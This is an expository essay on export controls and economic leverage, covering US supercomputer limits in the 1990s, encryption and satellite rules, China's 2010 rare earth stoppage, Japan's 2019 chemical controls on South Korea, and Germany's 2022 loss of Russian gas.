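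To find the upper bound, the Stanford team reviewed about 700 Pentagon computing projects and interviewed some of the engineers. Most research projects needed less than 1,000 Mtops, a level that could already no longer be controlled. One group of military uses, including developing underwater listening equipment and processing some radar images, began at about 7,000 Mtops. Another, including military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear explosions, began at about 10,000. In 1995 this left a usable gap between about 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops. By 1997 the lower bound would have reached the first group, and by 2000 it would have passed the start of both.

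Some uses would remain out of reach for longer. Goodman and colleagues estimated that processing sound from a planned set of underwater sensors towed behind a ship would take at least 120,000 Mtops. They expected engineers to invent new uses for faster machines, so they recommended recalculating both bounds every year.

The weakest part of the method is the estimate of what cannot be controlled. The researchers had about three months, and they set the two-year rule by judgement, acknowledging that some models might become impossible to control after only one year. They also based the military requirements on American practice, although engineers with slower computers may find more efficient ways to do the same calculation.

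### GAO against the Commerce Department

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limits, relying heavily on the Stanford study. The administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. China, Russia and India were in the third tier. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, but military buyers needed a licence for anything above 2,000 Mtops.

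Two years later GAO applied the foreign availability test and reached a very different conclusion from the Commerce Department's. American companies dominated the world market, and their foreign subsidiaries had to obey US controls. Only three other companies, all Japanese, competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to third-tier countries. One German company had made a few such sales, and a British company had never sold a machine outside the European Union. All three countries also had their own controls. American companies told GAO that they had lost no third-tier sales to foreign rivals.

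Computers made in third-tier countries did little to weaken this position. American officials estimated that Chinese and Indian machines performed at roughly 2,000 to 2,500 Mtops, though China claimed 13,000 for its latest model. Observers thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West. GAO concluded that these countries could not obtain computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources without restriction.

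The Commerce Department called foreign availability a "Cold War concept" and said that the number of computers in the world mattered, regardless of who had made them. It argued that licences would not prevent diversion when users already had tens of thousands or even millions of machines. It also said that computers were not a "choke point" for making weapons, because many military calculations ran well enough on slower machines.

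GAO replied in a companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Nobody had estimated what tracking them would cost, and the Commerce Department could not document its figure of millions. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 Mtops when, according to the study, anything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable.

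By GAO's own count, American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 Mtops or more between January 1996 and September 1997. Of those, 3,638 were below 7,000 Mtops and 329 were above it. If tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 machines and several thousand, the slower computers were probably too numerous to track, while the faster ones probably were not. That supports a line near 7,000 Mtops, though hardly for the reason the Commerce Department gave. The count excludes machines sold inside the United States, which their owners could also resell abroad.

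Some computers were diverted to foreign weapons and military research sites despite US export controls, and the number of undetected cases is unknown. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking US export law after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, China. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Sun computer was returned to the United States, but that after two years of negotiation the Russians only moved the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

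Even when inspectors found a computer where the buyer had said it was, they usually could not tell what it was calculating. China refused such visits until 1998, and by early 2002 about 700 inspections there were overdue.

GAO showed that supply was concentrated, but the Commerce Department was arguing about leakage. Suppose one country makes all the world's small servers, 10,000 a year, and a foreign weapons laboratory needs 20. The HHI is at its maximum of 10,000 and the coalition share is 100 percent, yet the laboratory gets everything it needs if one server in 500 is diverted to it. If the laboratory instead needs one large machine, and the country makes only 50 of those a year, the maker will probably notice that one is missing.

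Concentrated supply is therefore not enough to make export controls work when a good is small, cheap and numerous. The supplier must also control resale, which is harder when thousands of dealers and previous owners can sell the good. For the same reason, a target that needs only a few units is much harder to stop than one that needs to equip a whole industry.

### Clustering

A target could also link many ordinary computers over a network into a cluster, with each working on part of the same problem. A cluster might do as much work as a supercomputer, but the Mtops formula rated individual machines, and there was no approved way to apply it to a cluster.

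How much a cluster speeds up a calculation depends on how often its computers have to exchange results. Suppose a calculation takes one computer 1,000 hours. If it splits into 100 equal, independent parts, 100 computers can finish it in 10 hours. But if each computer has to wait nine hours for data from the others for every hour it calculates, the job takes 100 hours. The cluster is still ten times faster than a single computer, but its computers spend 90 percent of the time waiting.

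Codebreaking suits clusters of workstations because each computer can try different keys independently. Weather forecasting suited them badly in 1995, because the air in each part of a weather model affects the air next to it, so the computers have to keep exchanging data. The networks that joined workstations were then ten to a hundred times worse at moving data than the connections inside a supercomputer. In the tests that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, few programs ran much faster when more than about a dozen machines were used. A cluster that fills a room is also too large for a reconnaissance aircraft.

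Even so, they thought clusters could perform reasonably well on about two-thirds of the military research tasks they examined. A cluster's parts were all on open sale, and some of the software that joined them was free on the internet. American companies designed most of the processors, so the supply of processors was concentrated too, but the same processors went into ordinary workstations and personal computers.

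### From 1,500 to 190,000 Mtops

A buyer needed a licence for any computer above the limit, and the limits rose quickly after 1999. The table shows the limits for China, Russia and other third-tier countries, since figures for different tiers are not comparable.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (Mtops) | Limit for military buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
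| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes the increase in the limit since 1993, when it was 195 Mtops, as nearly a thousandfold. Much of that reflects the growing speed of all computers. In 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 Mtops, so the civilian limit of 7,000 equaled about 17 of them. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, and the limit of 190,000 equaled between 16 and 32 of them. Measured this way, the rule had loosened only a little, if at all, for civilian buyers, but a lot for military buyers, whose 1998 limit equaled only about five personal computers.

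The administration justified the last increase by telling Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each server rated at nearly 190,000 Mtops. GAO asked the ten companies and found that only Unisys, an American firm, was making one. The administration had acted after a letter from an industry coalition, and one of the coalition's two chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs.

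The Commerce Department had not carried out a foreign availability study. Officials said that the industry had made its case informally and that the department had no resources for such studies. The department was less accommodating towards makers of chipmaking equipment. When they presented evidence that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations, it did not accept that this showed foreign availability.

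The State Department agreed that the administration's report had gaps but still thought the computers could not be controlled, because buyers could link smaller machines into clusters. It pointed out that American nuclear weapons laboratories were moving to such networks too. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that selling China a finished server would spare it those difficulties. An October 2001 Defense Department study also found that clusters did not match the performance of single large machines. Defense officials disagreed about whether this gap still made the controls worth having.

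Computers of up to 190,000 Mtops met 98 percent of the Pentagon's own computing needs, so the new limit protected very few military uses. It also freed little trade. In 2001 American companies applied for only 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 Mtops or more, and the government approved 15. In the Stanford framework, a limit should be strict if clusters can't do the same military work, and loose otherwise. The administration never produced the study of military uses that would have shown whether clusters could do that work.

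In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group that included Russia, replaced CoCom. Members shared information and agreed on lists of goods but, unlike in CoCom, could not block one another's sales. In 2002 their common limit for computers was still 28,000 Mtops, and the United States had unilaterally set its own limit higher. Most members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. In December 2005 the group replaced Mtops with a new measure of speed, but a performance threshold remained the usual way to control computing. The United States used one again for AI chips in 2022.

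### Encryption and satellites

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Software is even harder to contain than a small computer, because anyone with one copy can make many more. Until the end of 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using a network of mostly idle computers. The version for Americans had 128-bit keys, with 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

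Foreign companies could easily write strong encryption themselves. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The German company Brokat sold banks software that added strong encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. The controls created much of the demand for this software.

But a count of products doesn't measure sales, and American browsers remained dominant abroad. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, a year after the United States freed most consumer encryption, but technology companies were failing everywhere at the time, so it is hard to say how much Brokat had depended on the controls. The controls may also have helped American intelligence agencies, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, even though anyone determined to get strong encryption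 could find it.

Commercial satellites were large, expensive and few, and a handful of American and European companies made most of them. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate whether two American makers, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. Congress then moved satellites to the stricter control list for weapons, effective in 1999. Shipping a satellite with American parts to a Chinese launch site now required American permission.

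The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts, and China launched several. American companies' share of the world market fell over the same period, and the industry blamed the controls. The companies probably lost some orders because of the controls, but demand for satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in about 2001, and European makers were already strong competitors.

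Replacing the American parts also proved harder than Alcatel's offer suggested. In 2013 the US government penalised Aeroflex, an American electronics maker, for exporting controlled parts without permission. Some of those parts had ended up in the supposedly unrestricted satellites, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the satellites. By then Congress had allowed the president to move most commercial satellites back to the more lenient list, though not for export to China.

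## Rare earths, chip chemicals and the theory of chokepoints, 2010 to 2019

In 2010 China produced between 90 and 97 percent of the world's rare earths, the 17 metals that go into strong magnets, refinery catalysts and glass polish. It had only about 30 percent of known reserves. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) attributes its much larger share of production mainly to low costs, weak environmental rules and state investment. The Mountain Pass mine in California, which had led the world in the 1980s, stopped production in 2002. By then most of the plants that could separate the metals from one another were also in China.

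An export ban looked unusually easy to organise. One government controlled nearly the whole supply, so it did not need to hold a coalition together, and many users had no good substitute at hand.

### The trawler dispute

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later Japanese importers began reporting that their rare earths had stopped leaving Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Some shipments resumed within days, but delays continued until mid-November.

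The Chinese government denied imposing an embargo, and researchers still disagree about whether it did. In July, China had announced a cut to its export quota that left the 2010 total about 40 percent below the previous year's. In September, Ifri, a French research institute, pointed out that exporters were quickly using up the quota, so a fall in shipments might have nothing to do with the trawler. Some later studies found no clear break in the trade data.

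Wang, Cook and Teixeira defend the usual account in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. Traders had not expected the quota to run out before late October, and even exporters with plenty of quota left stopped shipping. Monthly customs totals also combine cheap rare earths with scarce ones, and rising prices can hide a fall in tonnage. In a survey by Japan's economy ministry, all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported difficulties. Vekasi notes that Japanese companies had reason to exaggerate, but a manager at a rare earth manufacturer in China also told a Japanese newspaper that customs officers had ordered a halt until 29 September.

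A deliberate stoppage in late September therefore seems very likely. It is less clear who ordered it. Japanese officials believed the order came from the central government, while China's commerce minister suggested that exporters might be acting out of patriotism.

It is also unclear whether the stoppage led Japan to release the captain. He was freed only four days after the first shipments were blocked, too soon for a shortage to close many factories, so any pressure came from fear of what might follow. China had meanwhile detained four Japanese citizens and broken off official exchanges, which may have mattered more. Japan made no concessions on the islands themselves and effectively nationalised them in 2012.

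### The price spike and Gholz's argument

The July quota and the September scare sent prices up 10 to 45 times, depending on the metal, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. Cerium cost $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 and later reached $150.55, according to Human Progress, an advocacy website. If a 40 percent cut in supply alone caused that 36-fold rise, σ was about 0.14. The true figure was probably higher, because buyers were also hoarding and because the quota limited total weight, which gave exporters reason to ship more valuable metals instead of cerium.

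Eugene Gholz, an American political scientist, argued in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that markets had already weakened China's leverage. Investors had begun backing new production at Mountain Pass and by the Australian company Lynas before the dispute, so some extra supply arrived soon after it. Chinese exporters smuggled rare earths out, or shipped lightly processed alloys that the quota didn't cover. Many users also found they needed less. Some magnet makers used smaller amounts in their alloys, and some of their customers realised they had chosen rare earth magnets only because they were cheap and convenient.

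Japan's government offered about $513 million in subsidies. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to use less rare earth material or find substitutes, 62 to recycle it, and only seven to find new sources of supply. Makers of high-end glass replaced cerium polish with zirconium. Seaman (2012) reports in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* that Japan's rare earth imports fell from 28,500 tons in 2010 to 6,100 tons in the first half of 2012, though a weak economy and the 2011 earthquake account for much of the drop.

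China's direct share of Japan's imports fell from 82 to 49 percent over the same period, but this overstates the change. Another 15 percent came from Vietnam, which mined very little, and Laos, which had no rare earth mines. Some or all of it may have been Chinese metal sent through those countries, so China's true share could have been as high as 64 percent.

Alfaro and colleagues found that higher prices also led to a surge of patents outside China for technologies that use rare earths more efficiently or replace them. Their explanation depends on σ being below 1, which means that when an input's price rises, users cut their purchases by proportionately less. The input then takes a larger share of their costs, so saving some of it becomes more profitable. Outside China, export growth in industries that depended heavily on rare earths also rose modestly relative to other industries from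 2010 to 2018, compared with the years before. The increase was about a third of a percentage point a year for an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average. In their model, which treats China as the only supplier, this innovation offsets almost all the loss to other countries.

Companies may have been responding only to price, in which case they would have done the same without the trawler dispute. Vekasi tested this by comparing Japan with the United States, which faced the same quotas and prices but no embargo. Japan spread its purchases much more widely. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Japan was the world's largest importer and had more industry to protect.

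Rare earth prices were well below their peak long before 2015, although Alfaro and colleagues write that they stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed its restrictions that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. A US Defense Department report, as summarised by the American Geosciences Institute, found that world demand was 11.8 percent lower in 2013 than in 2010, with prices falling and supply growing.

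Low prices then undid some of the adjustment. Molycorp, which had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports was around 60 percent by weight in early 2018. It has since risen to about 70 percent, according to a Japanese think tank cited in *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*. China still does about 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing. Gholz was right that China's leverage in 2010 faded quickly, but much of the adjustment that reduced it was a response to high prices and weakened when they fell. From 2023 China used its position in minerals much more openly.

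### Three chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that South Korea's electronics industry needed. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans silicon wafers. Photoresist is a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on them. Fluorinated polyimide is a plastic for chips and displays. One bulk licence had previously covered many shipments, but exporters now needed approval for each contract. Japan cited national security and South Korea's lax handling of sensitive goods. Most observers saw the move as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

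The case comes close to an experiment because one government controlled three goods in the same way on the same day. The figures in the table, from Kim (2024) in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compare the value of imports with the average for the previous 18 months.

| | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's share of Korean imports before | 94 percent | 45 percent | 43 percent |
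| Imports from Japan in July 2019 | Up 92 percent | Up 9 percent | Down 83 percent |
| Average to December 2020 | Up 10 percent | Down 17 percent | Down 88 percent |
| Japan's share afterwards | 94 percent | 40 percent | 11 percent |
| Substitute | Stockpiles, and a Japanese-owned supplier in Belgium | Some Chinese material | Korean, Chinese and Taiwanese producers |
| Time to replace Japanese supply | Not replaced by the end of 2020 | Partly, within 18 months | Largely, within months |

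Korean companies could not replace Japanese photoresist, so they stockpiled it. Samsung also bought six to ten months' supply from a company in Belgium that belonged to JSR, a Japanese chemical firm, and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Kim leaves Belgium out when calculating Japan's share because the photoresist was still Japanese and only came through Belgium. Japan eased the rule for photoresist in December 2019.

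Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimate that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 percent, and find no such fall for the other two materials. China and Taiwan gained market share, but the value of Korea's imports from China also fell by about a third, so Korean producers must have filled much of the gap. By early 2021, ETNews, a Korean trade newspaper, was reporting that Soulbrain had doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and that SK Materials had learned to make the high-purity gas.

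The evidence on polyimide is less clear. A year after the controls began, an expert quoted in *One year since Japan's trade curbs on S. Korea* said that South Korea had become fully self-sufficient in it. That claim is hard to reconcile with imports from Japan, which were at more than four-fifths of their old value, although the customs category may well include other plastics.

Kim explains the pattern with a model in which a company can stockpile or switch suppliers. Fear that Japan might refuse a licence encourages stockpiling, while extra paperwork encourages switching. A company that gets nearly everything from Japan has nobody to switch to, so it stockpiles. The model accounts for photoresist. But Japan's share was nearly the same for polyimide and hydrogen fluoride, yet their imports moved very differently. The substitutes for hydrogen fluoride may have been better. Delays in issuing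 licences could also explain part of the sudden drop, since a chip factory can't normally test and approve a new chemical in a month.

The controls did not seriously damage South Korea's chip industry. Japan never formally refused to sell, and it lifted the controls in 2023 after the two countries' leaders agreed to restore normal trade. Japan's threat was strongest for photoresist, but shipments of it continued. Japanese suppliers did lose most of their Korean sales of hydrogen fluoride, which Korea could replace. Even so, three years after the controls began, Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Korea's push for self-sufficiency had stalled and that imports from Japan were rising again.

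### Farrell and Newman on weaponized interdependence

In the same summer, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published *Weaponized Interdependence* in the journal International Security. They argued that the networks that carry money and information around the world tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. Companies build the networks this way for efficiency, but a government with power over a hub can use it against other countries in two ways.

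Farrell and Newman named the *panopticon effect*, the ability to watch, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between thousands of banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorists' money.

The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to cut others off from a network. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran could find other buyers for some of its oil, but no other network reached nearly every bank in the world.

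A government can produce these effects only if the hub is within its legal reach and it has laws and agencies that can give the hub's owners orders. Few governments meet both conditions. The United States, for instance, could collect data from American internet companies on a huge scale but had much weaker legal means of cutting foreigners off from the internet. Farrell and Newman also expected threatened governments to try to build their own networks.

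The theory fits goods less well than networks. A payment network becomes more useful with every bank that joins, which puts a small rival at a serious disadvantage, whereas a small rare earth mine can sell its whole output without having to build a network. The two conditions still help explain why China and Japan got so little from their positions. In 2010 China had authority over the mines and processing plants but could not stop smuggling. Japan had a well-run licensing system, and the new licences gave officials detailed information about each Korean customer, a panopticon on a small scale. But the JSR supplier in Belgium could sell to Samsung without a Japanese licence.

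### Measuring leverage

Farrell and Newman describe where leverage comes from but don't measure it. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, built a measure from a trade model that develops Hirschman's ideas about dependence. In the model, countries order imports in advance. If a dispute then breaks out between two of them, each can threaten to withhold a good the other has ordered. The target can't find a new supplier in time, and how much it concedes depends on how much each side stands to lose.

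Country A's dependence on country B is the sum, over all goods, of

(1/θ) × (A's imports of the good from B ÷ A's total imports)

The trade elasticity θ equals σ − 1, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of a good. A low θ means that the good is hard to get elsewhere. B's power over A is A's dependence on B minus B's dependence on A.

Suppose A imports goods worth $100 billion a year. From B it buys furniture worth $10 billion, with a θ of 10, and a chip chemical worth $2 billion, with a θ of 1. The furniture adds 0.10/10, or 0.01, to A's dependence on B. The chemical adds 0.02/1, or 0.02, so it gives B twice as much leverage as the furniture does, though A buys only a fifth as much of it by value. B imports goods worth $200 billion, including furniture worth $20 billion from A, so its dependence on A is 0.10/10, or 0.01. B's power over A is therefore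 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.02, even though B buys more from A than it sells to A.

This measure is an approximation that works when B supplies only a small part of what A uses. At chokepoints B supplies nearly all of it. The model's exact formula for A's loss, per dollar that A normally spends on the good, is

−(1 + 1/θ) × ln(1 − x) − x

where x is B's share of A's supply. If B supplies 99 percent of the chemical, A loses about $8.20 for every dollar it normally spends. If another supplier has grown from 1 percent of the market to 10, so that B's share is 90 percent, the loss is about $3.70. The approximation would put the reduction in B's leverage at 9 percent, but the exact loss falls by 55 percent.

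Clayton and colleagues use the same growth, from 1 to 10 percent, to illustrate how much a small alternative supplier can weaken a dominant country. Olson's reasoning about shortages implies that the small supplier's few units go to the most valuable uses. In the example, the supplier doesn't have to increase its deliveries after the ban, but if it can, the dominant country's leverage falls further. Clayton and colleagues therefore advise vulnerable countries to find alternatives for a few true chokepoints and leave the rest of their trade alone. On that view, Japan didn't have to replace China as a source of rare earths to become much safer, so long as Lynas stayed in business.

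Liu and Yang applied their measure to trade between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with records of 19 million diplomatic events. When the imbalance of power between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their dealings increased by 38 percent the following year, or by 19 percent relative to the median pair. Those dealings include friendly talks and military threats. The increase shows that dependence attracts diplomatic attention, but Liu and Yang can't tell which country prevailed or what would have happened without the talks.

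The measure has other limits. In its basic form, it groups goods into broad customs categories, so a few million dollars' worth of a crucial chemical barely shows up in a category that includes fertilisers and medicines. It also leaves out the seller's losses, which Liu and Yang argue are small when a country sells only a little of its output to the target. That assumption fits Japan as a whole in 2019, but not its hydrogen fluoride makers.

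### How other countries respond

Countries also build up power in advance. Liu and Yang studied this through close elections that changed a country's foreign policy, since its trading partners had little control over the result. When relations worsened after such an election, trading partners reduced their dependence on that country, mostly by importing less from it.

Countries outside a dispute also seem to react to it. Davis and Ma (2025), in *Sanction Spillover and Trade Diversification*, studied how governments and companies respond when other countries impose trade sanctions on their trading partners. For each country and year from 1990 to 2020, they calculated the share of its trade with countries under such sanctions. Belarus's share jumped from 28 percent in 2013 to 87 percent in 2014, after the sanctions on Russia over Crimea. They then used a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to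 measure how concentrated each country's trade was on a few partners in the following years.

Greater exposure reduced concentration. On the usual 10,000-point scale, a country's index would fall by about 500 points within a year if its exposure rose from zero to 100 percent, and by more over five years. A rise in exposure like Belarus's would lower the index by about 300 points in the first year. The range of goods that countries traded hardly changed.

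Davis and Ma tested whether bystanders were helping sanctioned countries reroute their trade, which could explain the main result, but didn't find the new product flows that rerouting should create. They also found that exposed countries shifted trade towards their military allies and signed more trade agreements, which looks more like caution than smuggling. The main result is less certain when they leave out US-led sanctions, although it points in the same direction.

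Davis and Ma conclude that sanctions lose force as they become more common, because each one prompts other countries to spread their risks. Clayton and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that a dominant country may gain by committing to use its power rarely, since other countries will then have less reason to leave its network.

But a country can have many trading partners and still depend on just one of them for a crucial input. Davis and Ma found that trade in finished goods spread out more than trade in the parts and materials that factories use, which include most of the goods that give a supplier real leverage.

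## Russia since 2022: gas, oil and electronics

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it was selling gas and oil to the countries that opposed the invasion and buying electronics and machinery from them. Russia soon cut off most of its gas supply to Europe, and a Western-led coalition banned exports of thousands of products to Russia.

The first big argument was about Germany, which got about 55 percent of its gas from Russia by pipeline. Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Russian oil and coal looked much easier to replace because ships could bring both from other countries.

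### The forecast for Germany

On 7 March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues predicted in *What if?* that losing all Russian energy would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5 and 3 percent over the following year. They first estimated the gas shortage. Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas, and they assumed that other suppliers could quickly replace only 5 percentage points of this. Power stations could save about 20 points by burning coal instead, which would leave Germany 30 percent short.

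To turn that shortage into a loss of output, they used a formula with one main unknown, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between gas and everything else that goes into production. Suppose output is 1 before the cut-off and gas makes up a share α of national spending. If the gas supply falls to a fraction q of its old level while other inputs stay the same, output becomes

(α × q^(1 − 1/σ) + 1 − α)^(σ/(σ − 1))

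Gas made up about 1 percent of German spending, so α is 0.01, and a 30 percent shortage makes q 0.7. In earlier studies, σ for gas averaged about 0.18 within a year, but the economists assumed 0.1 to be cautious. The first exponent is then −9, and 0.7^(−9) is about 24.8. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 24.8 + 0.99, or 1.238. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.977, a loss of 2.3 percent. The economists rounded this up to 3 percent because the formula leaves out some effects, such as shops losing customers who have to spend more on heating.

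The table shows how much the result depends on σ and on the size of the shortage.

| σ | Loss of output with 20 percent less gas | Loss of output with 30 percent less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| 0.05 | 2.7 percent | 11.3 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.7 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 1 | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) emphasises the drop from 20 percent to 2.7 percent in the middle column. Even a very low elasticity is much better than none, because gas is a small part of the economy. But in the right-hand column, where the shortage is 30 percent, halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 2.3 to 11.3 percent, close to the gloomiest forecasts of the time. Nobody had measured σ during a shortage that large, and Bachmann and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to estimate.

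They also had a way to check whether an assumed σ was plausible. When users can't replace an input, its price soars and it takes up a growing share of spending. The loss is roughly

s × ln(1/q) + ½ × Δs × ln(1/q)

where s is the share of gas imports in national spending before the cut-off and Δs is the increase in that share. If the share quadruples from 1.2 to 4.8 percent and gas imports fall by 30 percent, the loss is about 0.4 + 0.6, or 1 percent. Most people find it easier to judge whether Germany would really spend a fifth of its income on gas than whether σ is 0.05 or 0.1. By this test the estimate of 2.3 percent was already pessimistic, since it implies that gas would take up about 20 percent of spending.

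### The fear of broken supply chains

Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked in an interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

The main worry about a gas cutoff was that the damage would spread. Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, argued that a shortage would disrupt the manufacturers that use most gas, and then the firms that depend on their products. For example, a glassworks without gas can't supply the bottles a drug company needs to sell its medicine. If every firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, a 30 percent fall in the glassworks' output cuts output by 30 percent at every later stage of the chain. American planners had made much the same assumption about ball bearings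 in 1943. According to Moll and colleagues, Krebs and the research firm Prognos both predicted losses of 12 percent. A trade union federation had paid for one study and a business association for the other.

The economists on the other side accepted that a particular furnace might run only on gas. But a bottling company can buy foreign glass, and a fertiliser maker can buy foreign ammonia, so a country can import products made with gas instead of the gas itself. Moll and colleagues cite a study which found that about 300 products accounted for about 90 percent of German industry's gas use, and that most of them trade widely on world markets. So σ can be close to zero in each factory and still much higher for the economy as a whole.

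Company managers knew their own plants better than economists did. They also had reason to exaggerate, because many had built their businesses on cheap Russian gas. The government sided with them and kept buying Russian gas.

### What happened when the gas stopped

In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main gas pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of normal. It then reduced the flow to 20 percent, and stopped it at the end of August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

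Moll and colleagues compare the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in the three previous years. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its earlier consumption. Extra gas from other countries replaced about 33 of those 41 percentage points, with Norway supplying almost half of the extra gas and LNG much of the rest. Consumption fell by 20 percent, which covered the remaining shortage and let Germany put more gas into storage. Industry used 26 percent less, and households and small businesses 17 percent less. Many people heated fewer rooms or turned the heating down, giving up the kind of low-value use that Olson expected a rich country to cut first.

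German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of that year and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by nearly 20 percent, but output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and got more from its plants abroad, including in the United States. The damage did not spread along supply chains the way Krebs and Brudermüller had feared.

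Germany's economy might have grown faster without the cut-off, so comparing GDP with the previous year doesn't show what the cut-off cost. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the forecast, instead compares actual GDP with what the country's main research institutes had expected in the spring of 2022. Over the four quarters from July 2022, GDP was 1.9 percent lower than expected, and the gap reached 3 percent after a year. That is near the top of the range the economists had predicted. It probably overstates the effect of losing the gas, since it includes the effects of that year's other setbacks.

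The assumption about σ also held up fairly well. Gas rose from about 1 percent of German spending before the crisis to about 4 percent at the peak. If spending on gas quadrupled while use fell by a fifth, its price rose about fivefold, which implies a σ of about 0.14. The check is rough, because the peak was brief and many households were still paying the old price under long contracts.

Moll and Schularick had helped to write the forecast they were assessing, but the GDP figures are public, and a loss near 12 percent is very hard to reconcile with them. The forecast was less accurate about where the savings would come from. It underestimated how much gas other countries could supply, and it predicted large savings by power stations, which saved almost nothing.

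### Mild weather, new terminals and other luck

The weather explains little of the result, though many people credited a warm winter. The average temperature that winter was 2.9°C, slightly lower than the average of the previous four winters. Over the whole of 2022, slightly mild weather accounted for about 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas saved, or about 13 percent. October was unusually warm, but Germany had little room to store the extra gas because its stores were nearly full by then.

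Germany's new LNG terminals also contributed little that winter. The first opened on 17 December 2022, and by the end of March the terminals had supplied gas equal to about 3 percent of earlier consumption. Most of Germany's LNG came through terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, because these already existed and had pipeline connections to Germany.

Europe also had some bad luck. Many French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought reduced hydroelectric power, so European power stations had to burn gas that they could otherwise have saved. A fire also closed a large American LNG plant for eight months. It helped that Asian countries imported less LNG than usual, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to a weak Chinese economy and how much to European buyers bidding up the price. Poorer importers such as Pakistan and Bangladesh could not match those bids, so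 part of the burden of Germany's adjustment fell on them.

Policy helped as well. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that the forecast assumed people would still have a reason to save gas, and that governments often remove it. Germany preserved that reason by paying households a fixed sum based on their past use. If a household had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to 25, the government paid the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80 percent of its past use, or €1,040. The household kept this money however much gas it used, so each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut its bill by 25 cents. Under a price cap of 12 cents, each would have cut its bill by only 12 cents.

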